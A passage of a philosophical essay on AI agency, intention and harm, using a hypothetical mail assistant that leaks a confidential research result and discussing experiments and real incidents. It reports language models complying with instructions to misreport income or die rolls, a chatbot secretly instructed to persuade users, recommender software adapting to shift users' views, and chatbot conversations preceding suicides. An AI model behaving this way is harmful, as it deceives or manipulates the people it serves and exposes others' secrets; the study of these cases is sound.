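Once it has adjusted, the learner again wins about 80 meetings per hundred, while the fixed rule wins 50, so the learner is an agent with respect to meetings and the fixed rule is not. MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not detect this difference. Both versions score the full 0.69 before the swap, and the fixed rule still scores 0.69 afterwards, because the measure counts reliably choosing the worse option as just as goal-directed as reliably choosing the better one. They mention that one could give such cases a negative score instead.

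The learner has to be able to detect the change. Suppose that before the swap it had sent a hundred replies of each length, and the short ones had won 80 meetings and the long ones 50. If it now sends only the kind with the better overall average, it may keep sending short replies for a very long time, because their average falls towards 50%, which is no worse than the old average for long ones. If it keeps trying both kinds equally, both averages reach 65% after another hundred of each, and after that long replies have the higher average. An experimenter who stopped too early would mistake a slow learner for a system that follows a fixed rule.

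Kenton and colleagues add two checks. One is whether the system adapts because of what its actions bring about. We could make short and long replies equally likely to lead to a meeting, at 65%, and then lower both rates to 30%. A system that chooses a reply length to get meetings has no reason to switch, so if it does, something else caused the change.

The other check separates goals from means. Perhaps meetings matter to the assistant only because the leader rates it well after each one. We could make her ratings independent of meetings and swap the 80% and 50% again. If the assistant stops adapting, the rating was its goal and meetings were a means to it.

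Under this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with its design process is one, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The finished policy is usually fixed, so the agent is the training process, which would have produced a different policy if actions had different effects.

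A language model's parameters also stay fixed while people use it, but its output depends on its input. An assistant that reads a log of which replies led to meetings could switch to long replies without retraining. The model might then pass the test with the log but fail without it. Because the log belongs to the harness, the verdict depends on whether we count the harness as part of the system.

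Kenton and colleagues accept this. They say that whether something counts as a decision depends on which other variables are in the causal model, and that a coarser or finer choice of variables may affect whether an agent appears. MacDermott and Everitt, who worked on both papers, later joined in criticising the earlier method for requiring people to label some variables by hand and giving only a yes-or-no answer. Still, once the leader and the engineer agree on the variables, they can settle their argument by experiment, which Floridi and Sanders' criteria don't let them do.

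### Agency by degrees

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, doubt that a yes-or-no answer is worth having. They list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

1. representing its surroundings, its own state and its options
2. having goals
3. assigning expected values to possible actions
4. selecting and starting an action
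5. planning and monitoring a sequence of actions
6. learning when results differ from expectations
7. doing all this without outside control

Chai and Railton are willing to call both a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner agents, provided we remember how limited they are, whereas a grain of sand tossed about by the current has no agency. The larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. The vacuum cleaner can learn a map of the room and start itself when the floor is dusty.

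On this scheme, the mailbox assistant plans fairly well and, if its parameters are fixed, learns little. Its independence from outside control is low in A and high in C, even though both run the same model. At least one of the seven capacities therefore depends on how people set up the system, so a university can reduce the assistant's agency without changing the model.

Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, but the systems form their own sub-goals and plans. This freedom is both useful and risky because people don't direct each step. A driverless taxi would be useless if passengers had to specify every turn, and it must sometimes react before anybody could step in. Similarly, when the leader tells the assistant to "be helpful to the press", she leaves it to work out what helpfulness requires. She can learn from a profile of its capacities where to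 expect trouble, but not how much agency it takes for a leak to be the assistant's doing.

### Agency as a status

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that even a graded account makes the basic mistake of treating agency as something a system has. They call talk of AI's "increasing agency" nonsensical. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to things, in particular situations. The sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues call this "social licensing".

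Timaite and Castelle cite as evidence a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not. They also cite languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can mark the active participant in an event, which lets anthropologists observe who gets this status and when. They warn that companies have an interest in who gets it, because a firm whose product counts as an agent can shift blame onto the product. They also criticise Latour's approach because granting agency to things may hide the power of the people behind them.

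There may still be something to find out when observers disagree. Two people can argue over whether the assistant is an agent while agreeing that it switched to long replies after the swap. Timaite and Castelle could answer that the experiment establishes only that the assistant adapts, and that calling this "agency" is a further choice with social consequences. This is a good answer for questions of blame. When California's legislature barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, it withheld a status from AI systems without testing any.

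### Who can do wrong

Floridi and Sanders think that a system can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They set a threshold on what an observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. By this standard, Amazon's rating program would count as a moral agent that did wrong, because it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". It would be "accountable" but not responsible, meaning that people could modify, disconnect or delete it.

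Fritz and colleagues reply that only humans are moral agents. Avalanches, chainsaws, rabid dogs and falling roof tiles hurt people, but nobody calls them moral agents. Amazon could shut down its program without calling it a moral agent, so the label adds nothing. The label may also do harm if people stop looking for whoever was responsible once they have found an "agent". Fritz and colleagues would rather call the computer a "factor" or a "cause". They regret that even Deborah Johnson, who reserves responsibility for humans, speaks of computers as having agency.

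Most of this is an argument about whether a word is useful, and it works well for a program that rates CVs, but it doesn't show that no machine could be a moral agent. Keshet excludes language models more directly, arguing that a responsible agent must own its commitments and be guided by reasons, and that a model's outputs are neither owned nor guided in this way. This argument is only as strong as Keshet's case that a model has no beliefs or desires.

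Fritz and colleagues also object to Verbeek, though they admire his description of how people and computers interact. They argue that if moral agency emerges only from a person and a technology together, it becomes hard to hold any individual responsible, and that the interaction must begin with someone who is free to reflect and decide. This objection counts against Verbeek's idea of shared moral agency, but a mediation account does not need that idea. Someone who holds such an account can say that the approval screen in setting B kept the leader from seeing the sentence, and still ask separately what she and the screen's designer each should have done.

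### From agency to harm

It is tempting to go from the fact that a system behaves like an agent to an agent account of the harm it is involved in. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The assistant adapts its behaviour to reach a goal, so it is an agent in a functional sense.
2. The goals, choices and dispositions of such an agent explain what it does.
3. What the assistant did caused the leak.
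4. Therefore the assistant's own goals, choices and dispositions explain the leak.

Premise 1 may be true of an assistant that reads a log of its results and false of the same model without the log.

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because agents do many things that don't serve their goals. The leader is an agent but disclosed the result by accident in A. An assistant that learned to write long replies to win meetings may leak material only because long replies have room for more of it. We can check by applying Kenton and colleagues' test to the disclosures. Suppose that replies with unpublished material get a grateful answer 80% of the time and other replies 50%. If we swap these rates and the assistant stops disclosing, disclosure was a means to getting grateful answers. If it keeps disclosing, the leak was a by-product, and that goal doesn't explain it.

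Dispositions, however, don't require agency. An assistant that follows a fixed rule to copy anything relevant from the mailbox will leak information predictably, and changing the rule will stop the leak. An account that treats the assistant as an agent but relies only on such a disposition can be correct about the leak and lead to the right repair, even if the assistant fails every test of agency.

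Premise 3 holds in C. In A and B, the assistant's text contributed to the leak, but nothing would have reached the journalist if the leader hadn't sent or approved it.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that the assistant deserves blame. *Can artificial agents act?* argues that purposeful behaviour is enough for agency. Its author, Striano, also doubts that builders are always responsible for what their systems do, and writes that blaming them for behaviour they could not immediately foresee would be like blaming an author's parents or teachers for the author's article. But unlike an author, the assistant can't answer for what it does. Its builders also sold it to a university, where it has access to mail, and parents do nothing comparable with a child.

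*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a response to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. A functional definition can't answer this, because it describes what the program does and leaves out what the designer owed other people.

### Which claim competes with mediation

A system can be both an agent and a mediator. Kenton and colleagues discuss software that recommends content and may push users towards extreme views, because users with extreme views click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the software for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The software would then seem to have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

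Kenton and colleagues found a flaw in this proposal. Developers commonly build the model of the user from past clicks. If they do, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the predicted clicks and therefore the software's policy, so the software would be adapting to its own influence on people.

A mediation account can describe how such software changes what users see and want. The causal test determines whether the software's policy responds to this change or the change is only a side effect. An ultrasound scanner also changes the decisions parents face, but it would produce the same images however they reacted. Mediation theory has no test of its own for this difference, but its proponents can use Kenton and colleagues' test without giving up any of the theory's claims.

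The other functional claims are also compatible with mediation. A mediator can meet Floridi and Sanders' criteria, and attributing goals to it can be the best way to predict its behavior. People can also grant it the status of an agent, and a chat window that encourages them to do so is an example of mediation.

The claim that competes with a mediation account is that the system acts on its own beliefs and desires. If a human secretary sold the unpublished result to a newspaper, we would explain the leak by the secretary's reasons, and the leader's morning instructions would only have given the secretary the opportunity. If the assistant had such reasons, its leak would need the same kind of explanation. Moral agency in Keshet's demanding sense conflicts with a mediation account only because it presupposes such reasons.

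Even then, the two accounts can still agree about some leaks. If a secretary disclosed the result because the leader had asked for helpfulness to the press, the secretary's reasons would come partly from the leader. A mediation account can trace those reasons to the leader's instruction and describe how the secretary's reading changed it. If the aim behind the leak came from nobody's instruction, the account has no such starting point.

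## Intention: whose aim the outcome expresses

Tracing an aim to its source is hard because "intentionality" has two meanings. In ethics, it usually concerns intending, which is deciding and meaning to do something. In phenomenology, it means directedness, or being about something. When the research leader dreads the journalist's call, her dread is directed at the call, but she doesn't intend anything by it.

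Redaelli (2022), in *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, explains how Verbeek connects intention with directedness. People can't form an intention unless they are already directed at the world and interpreting it. A device, however, can select from the world in its own way, which is a kind of directedness, without intending anything. Ihde's example is a sound recorder, which picks up background noise more loudly than people do when they listen only for what matters to them.

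Much of the dispute about AI and intention comes from confusing these ideas. Software can select things in ways that nobody chose and still intend nothing. So the assistant's reply can plainly be about the journalist's question without the assistant having meant to answer it, and even if software can't mean anything, it doesn't follow that people chose everything in the reply.

### A suggestion that the leader accepts

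In setting A, the leader sent a draft without noticing the leaked result, so she never aimed to disclose it. Her aim is harder to identify if she reads the words. Suppose she is typing the reply herself and has written "This year we have mostly been working on", meaning to finish with something general about her field. The assistant suggests an ending that describes the unpublished result, which it found in the old exchange with her collaborator. She reads the suggestion, thinks it is what a journalist would want, and accepts it. She has forgotten that the collaborator asked her to keep the result quiet.

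Ten seconds earlier, she hadn't thought of mentioning the result, and now she intends to. An instrumentalist would call this her aim, while someone who sees the assistant as an agent might call it the assistant's. The answer is more complicated under four other accounts.

### Johnson: designer, artifact and user

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson starts from a version of the standard theory of action that also requires the agent to have an intention to act and the action to affect someone it can help or harm. She grants that computers can meet every condition except the one about the agent's mental state. Even if we described a computer's internal states as mental, she argues, it would still lack an "intending to act".

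Johnson's example is two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. Each believes she is about to do something reprehensible, wants to stop her, and sees a gun at hand. John shoots and Jack doesn't. Johnson attributes the difference to John's intending, which comes from his freedom, and admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Some computers also behave unpredictably, but she says we have no way of knowing whether they are free in the way people are. That is a reason for doubt, but it does not support her conclusion that computers "can never be" independent moral agents.

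She does think computers have intentionality in the sense of directedness, because their designers set them up to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. A search engine's programmers make it respond to queries without specifying the result of each one. Using it therefore involves the intentionality of the designer, the system and the user.

Johnson applies this to a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded under any sufficient weight. She also considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants worms in them and learns which techniques work best. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does, but this does not change her analysis, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn"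 and the people who release it are taking a risk.

On this account, the leader supplied the intention to answer, the designers supplied a system that completes sentences with relevant material, and the assistant supplied the words. None of them aimed to break a confidence. Johnson's account is useful because it gives an investigator reason to examine all three, but it places the user's intention too early for this case. In her account, users already intend something when they start a device, whereas the leader came to intend the disclosure only after she had seen the suggestion.

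The philosopher David Gunkel objects that Johnson's view is still close to instrumentalism, because under it humans remain the only legitimate moral agents. Others object that learning systems can develop behavior that no designer or user had in mind. Johnson's point about risk may show who is to blame for such behavior, but it doesn't explain why the assistant suggested this result instead of another.

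### Verbeek: composite intention

Verbeek gives the device a larger part in forming the user's aim. He uses the term "composite intentionality" for cases where a person is directed at something that a technology is itself directed at. For example, the Dutch photographer Wouter Hooijmans takes landscapes by starlight with exposures of several hours. The camera records only what lasts, leaving no trace of passing animals or ripples on the water, so a viewer sees a landscape that no eye could have seen.

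Some technologies construct what people see. The Dutch artists De Realisten make stereoscopic photographs of objects that have the same shape but are made of different materials, such as wood and bronze. Through a 3D viewer, the images merge into a realistic object that doesn't exist.

In the mailbox, the assistant selects the collaborator's result because it fits the half-written sentence, and the leader then considers that result. Redaelli thinks composite intentionality suits AI especially well. He argues that because AI systems adapt to their circumstances, the combination of human and technology produces more than the sum of its parts. This describes the leader's ten seconds better than Johnson's account does, because it explains how the result came to seem worth saying.

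But the photographs are examples of seeing, and a composite intention would have to be a shared *aim*. The leader's new aim is composite in the sense that neither she nor the assistant had it alone, since she had forgotten the result and the assistant, as far as anyone knows, doesn't want journalists to learn things. It is less clear that they share the aim, because she is the one who wants the sentence in the reply, and she could change her mind and delete it. Even if they jointly produced the option, they may not have jointly intended it.

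Even readers who find Verbeek's theory useful complain that his vocabulary is opaque. He doesn't hold ultrasound scanners responsible for anything, but he writes of the "morality of things" and of technology as a moral agent, which sounds as if a scanner had the same moral standing as the parents. "Intentionality" is similarly misleading, because most readers will take it to mean intending. According to Redaelli, Verbeek even connects the unforeseen effects of artifacts with a certain notion of freedom, although in his account of ultrasound he uses "freedom" for the way parents relate to the scanner's influence.

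Verbeek has replied to critics that we need to rethink moral agency itself rather than check technologies against a ready-made criterion for it. Philosophers can revise a concept, but a claim that uses the new sense doesn't support conclusions that use the old one. If the assistant's "intentionality" means that it selects some things and leaves out others, then it contributed to the leak, but we can't conclude from this whether it meant to. Verbeek's main observations still hold if we replace "intentionality" with "selection", and they become easier to test.

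### Redaelli: aims that exceed their sources

In a later paper, *Intentionality gap and preter-intentionality in generative artificial intelligence*, Redaelli (2025) argues that human intentions explain less and less of what generative AI systems do. As systems become more autonomous, it becomes harder to hold people responsible for what the systems do (the "responsibility gap") and to reconstruct how a system reached a result. Redaelli infers that it is harder still to trace a system's intentionality back to the intentions of its developers and users, which he calls the "intentionality gap".

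Redaelli calls what such systems do "preter-intentional", from the Latin for "beyond". The system's intentionality incorporates human intentions and also goes beyond them. He denies that this is just another name for unintended consequences. Johnson's landmine example shows why someone might want the distinction. The child's death was unintended, but the mine did exactly what its designers built it to do. By contrast, the assistant produced a sentence that nobody had specified. The sentence suited both the journalist's question and the leader's opening words, so it looks deliberate even if nobody intended it.

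Part of the gap, however, may come from our ignorance of how the system worked. Suppose the logs show that the harness searched the mailbox for recent results, ranked the collaborator's message highest and passed it to the model. We could then trace the sentence to developers' decisions much more easily, although the system itself would be the same. To show that the system's directedness exceeds human aims, we would need something that remains unexplained after a good investigation.

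The idea also fits setting C, where the assistant replies on its own, better than it fits the accepted suggestion. Nobody intends the sentence in C, but at least one person does once the leader has read and chosen the suggested words.

### An intention that is still forming

*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) begins with almost the same situation as the leader's. At a conference, you say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too... and you can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse". You finish the sentence with it, and the sentence now expresses your opinion in your words. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think generative AI will increasingly play the colleague's part.

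Writers often discover what they want to say by writing it, then look at the result and keep it or decide it isn't what they meant. Some argue that the standard theory of action has difficulty with this because it puts the belief and the desire before the action. Both the writing and the checking used to depend on the writer, but a language model can now take part in either.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term "midtended cognition", a blend of "intended" and "extended", for cases where a generative system's output becomes part of a person's intentional creation of something and the person keeps some sense of being its author. They don't consider the system purposeful, but they call its output "purpose-structured" because the system learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes.

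They describe such cases along two dimensions, depth and width. Depth depends on the size of the pieces that person and machine exchange. If the assistant supplies a whole email, the exchange is more like a conversation, as when co-authors write separate sections and revise each other's. Midtention needs smaller pieces, such as words. At the far end, a device connected to the brain could intervene in neural activity. They call this "introtension" and consider it still out of reach for the public.

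The leader's suggestion counts as midtention because it finished a sentence she had started, while the full draft in A does not count. A complete sentence is a borderline case, since Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo list sentences among the larger creative units. The category would matter more if it predicted something, such as that people miss confidential details more often when software finishes their sentences than when it writes the whole message. That would be easy to test, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo offer no evidence on it.

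Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed, through the whole text and selected documents, to everything the person has ever written or read. An assistant with access only to the current reply could hardly have suggested the collaborator's leaked result. Giving it the whole mailbox makes its suggestions sound more like the leader, but also gives it more of other people's secrets that it could include in them.

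Of the four accounts, this one best describes how the leader's aim changed. Its weak point is the sense of authorship. According to Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, people may adopt a suggestion because it predicts what they were about to say, or because they could have reached it with more research. But they may also do so out of trust, laziness or fear that the machine writes better than they do. The leader can feel that a sentence is hers in any of these cases. The feeling doesn't show that she had good reasons for accepting it or give her the right to announce the result.

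### Rolling dice by proxy

Examples like these can't show how often a technology changes what its users want. The closest experimental test is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the same title.

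In the basic task, people could earn a little more money by lying. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others told a simple program how to report for them.

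| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Own report | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Rules | Chose a number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports, from honest to always six | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to these methods. In a second study, with 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose to report for themselves instead. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were similar to those in the first study.

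A participant who turned the dial towards profit never had to name a false number. The program picked rolls at random and altered them until the total reached a target set by the dial. It had no beliefs or desires that could explain the difference between the groups, so an agent account explains little here. How people gave their instructions changed what they asked for, as a mediation account would predict.

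The 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers counted. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have chosen that setting about 14% of the time, and the full-profit setting equally often. But the institute reports that over 84% of people who used the dial were dishonest and that between a third and a half of those cheated as much as possible, which is at least 28% of everyone who used it. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

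### Did anyone's aim change?

Köbis and colleagues explain their results by people's moral discomfort with lying. People may want the extra cents but not want to see themselves as cheats, and a dial lets them ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. If that is right, they wanted the money all along and the dial made it easier to act on that desire. Latour's claim that a new goal appears is stronger, and these results don't establish it. A mediation account doesn't need that claim, because a technology that changes what people do without changing what they want still mediates their action.

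Delegation could make lying morally easier in at least two ways. It could create moral distance, since something else does the lying, and deniability, since the person never spells out the lie. People who wrote rules had little deniability, because they had to enter every false number, yet they were still about 20 percentage points less honest than people who reported for themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. Distance might account for that drop, and deniability for much of the further drop to 15%.

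The methods also differ in other ways, so this division is only a guess. A dial marked "maximize profit" presents profit as an option, and some people may have taken that as permission. The results held when the researchers changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but the new labels still presented profit as an option.

The comparison also cannot show that any one person's aim changed, because each participant in the first study used only one method. A follow-up could have people use the dial and then report ten more rolls themselves. If about 95% of them were honest again, the dial probably only gave them cover for cheating. If many kept cheating, that would be better evidence that they had acquired a new aim, or at least a new habit.

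### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a person and once for a chatbot. The writers themselves classified about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with rules. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people. There was a small difference in a version about taxes, in which the tax went to the Red Cross. Participants wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income on average and machines to declare 82.9%. The form of the instruction seems to matter much more than whether a person or a machine receives it.

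The models followed instructions to cheat fully much more often than human agents did. Human agents complied about 40% of the time in the die-roll task and 25% in the tax task, although they earned a bonus for complying. The models complied about 95% and 60% of the time. The difference remained when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for machines and vice versa, so it wasn't due to the wording.

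In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues show that people and the model GPT-4 were equally likely to report all the income in the tax task when told to report none, at 35% each. But 39% of the people compromised by declaring part of it, while GPT-4 did so only 4% of the time.

In Latour's terms, the models were often intermediaries for a dishonest aim, because they passed it on unchanged, while the people were more often mediators. An agent account is useful here because the outcome of the same instruction depends on who carries it out. But the disposition to comply can depend on the prompt as well as the model. Compliance fell most when the researchers ended the instruction with an added sentence expressly prohibiting misreporting. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may differ for current ones.

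Delegation can make people behave better or worse. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group has to raise enough money together to avoid a likely loss. The paper also cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber that shows delegation to humans can be selfish: people who had to share money through human agents tended to choose the agents who gave away the least. To predict how delegating a task will change someone's behavior, we therefore also need to know what the task rewards and how they give their instructions.

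The leader's morning instructions in C resemble the dial more than the rules, because "be helpful to the press" and "respect confidentiality" are both goals. Unlike the participants, she gains nothing from a breach, so she has no reason to want deniability. But she also never had to decide what the assistant should do when a journalist asks about unpublished work. If the harness had required her to write a rule for that case, she would probably have thought of her collaborator.

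## Harm: which injuries each account can explain

People have linked AI systems to much worse injuries than a leaked result, including deaths. Such harms happen in three ways. A system may change what someone perceives or how they judge it, and that person then does the damage, as when the research leader approves a reply based on a one-line summary. Regular use may change a skill or a practice, so that the harm occurs when nobody is using the system. Or the system itself may take the harmful action, as in setting C, where it sends the reply while the leader is teaching.

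The clearest way to compare the accounts on these cases is by the change each one recommends to prevent the harm.

### A school on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but US officials have confirmed American involvement to reporters. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Geo News, 2026).

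American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir. According to Air Force Times, Maven combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar data and signals intelligence, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages.

Most of what is known about Maven's role comes from anonymous officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. US databases listed the compound as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls seem to have separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. A 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst spotted changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected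 to the main targeting database. Personnel later fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for day one.

The same officials said that work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. The group at US Central Command that works to limit civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before the strike.

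Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is close to instrumentalism, on which the military put a wrong record into a tool and the tool processed it. The fix would then be to keep the records up to date, which would very probably have saved the school whatever software the planners used.

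An agent account explains less in this case, because nobody has reported that Maven pursued a goal of its own. We could still describe Maven as disposed to accept database labels without checking them, and changing that might have helped. Torpey reports that after the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

On a mediation account, the planners set out to hit military sites, and Maven changed how they judged which sites were military. It showed them an old record as a current recommendation. If some planners assumed the software had already looked for contradictions, they had a reason to skip a check they would otherwise have made. The useful changes would then be to display the age of each record, state what the software does not check, and give people enough time to review the records themselves.

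Other leaks complicate this explanation. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A better screen might have saved the school if planners relied on a warning that never came. But if they ignored the warnings they had, one more alert would probably have done little, and whoever set the pace is at fault. The two sets of leaks may also concern different software or people.

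The pace matters even if Maven had no effect on any single judgment. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. Suppose, for illustration, that one record in 500 lists a civilian building as a military one. A force that strikes 100 targets should expect 0.2 such mistakes, while one that strikes 13,000, the number in the war's first month, should expect 26.

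The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. In July, its leaders were still holding off on a standard intelligence review, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). A letter to the defense secretary, published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), concerns target lists selected before the strikes began, so the decisive choice may have come before Maven recommended anything. The public doesn't know what the planners saw, how long they looked at it, or whether they would have chosen the same target without the software. For now, over-reliance on AI is a plausible contributing cause, but the outdated record is a much better supported one.

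### Conversations before two suicides

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused his death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed his suicidal thoughts with it. His parents sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but did not end the conversation. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had misused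 the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI's defense is also instrumentalist, but it is weaker than Palantir's. Maven's users were trained staff who could have consulted other sources. A chatbot for the general public, however, will certainly reach some teenagers in distress, and terms of service are unlikely to stop them from talking to it about how they feel.

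An agent account explains more in these cases than it does in Minab. A model may tend to agree with its user, stay in character and keep the conversation going whatever the subject, and a company can measure and reduce these tendencies before release. But they also depend on how people use the model. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. A model that passes a test of single replies could therefore still fail a lonely teenager after months of conversation.

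A mediation account starts with the boys' search for someone to talk to. A chat window that answers at any hour, remembers earlier conversations and never gets tired can come to seem like the only one who understands, and it makes the other people in a teenager's life easier to avoid. This explanation points to changes outside the model, such as alerts to parents, limits on long sessions, and handing a conversation over to a person. OpenAI has since introduced parental controls, and Character.AI has stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

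Nobody can establish whether either boy would have lived if he had never used a chatbot, or if its replies had been different. Suicide usually has several causes, and OpenAI says Raine had shown serious risk factors long before he used ChatGPT. The logs do record what a chatbot wrote and when, which is enough to identify dangerous replies and to justify preventing them.

### How much hidden persuasion achieves

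Mediation theory gives us reason to suspect that technologies influence people most when people don't notice. A large field experiment lets us check this for political opinions. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot platform and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions for another eight weeks.

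One version of the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about the economy. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

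| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The effect of one percentage point is not distinguishable from zero, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. It might seem that the effect was small mainly because the subject rarely came up. 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the platform.

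But rarity is only part of the explanation. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on each was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose chats offered few, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark probably persuades much less than a sustained argument. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

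The comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a separate test on the same platform, people had to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times that of the covert campaign.

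The covert campaign was not entirely hidden, since people exposed to it were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could push harder, or train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, but users would then be more likely to notice.

These results count against the idea that a chatbot can change what millions of people believe by slipping in covert remarks. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of influence. Nobody had to change the planners' opinions for the school in Minab to end up on a list, and in the die-roll experiments a dial made many people dishonest without any argument. Raine's conversations were about his own troubles and went on for months, so they resemble the open conversation more than the covert remarks in length and directness. But the results concern adults' views of a government payment,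 which are a poor guide to a teenager's despair.

### Doctors with the system switched off

Some harm may appear only when the AI system is not in use. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how well doctors who had become used to such a tool performed without it.

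Four Polish centres introduced the tool at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. Budzyń and colleagues compared the unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the tool's introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they had the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, in patients they examined without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

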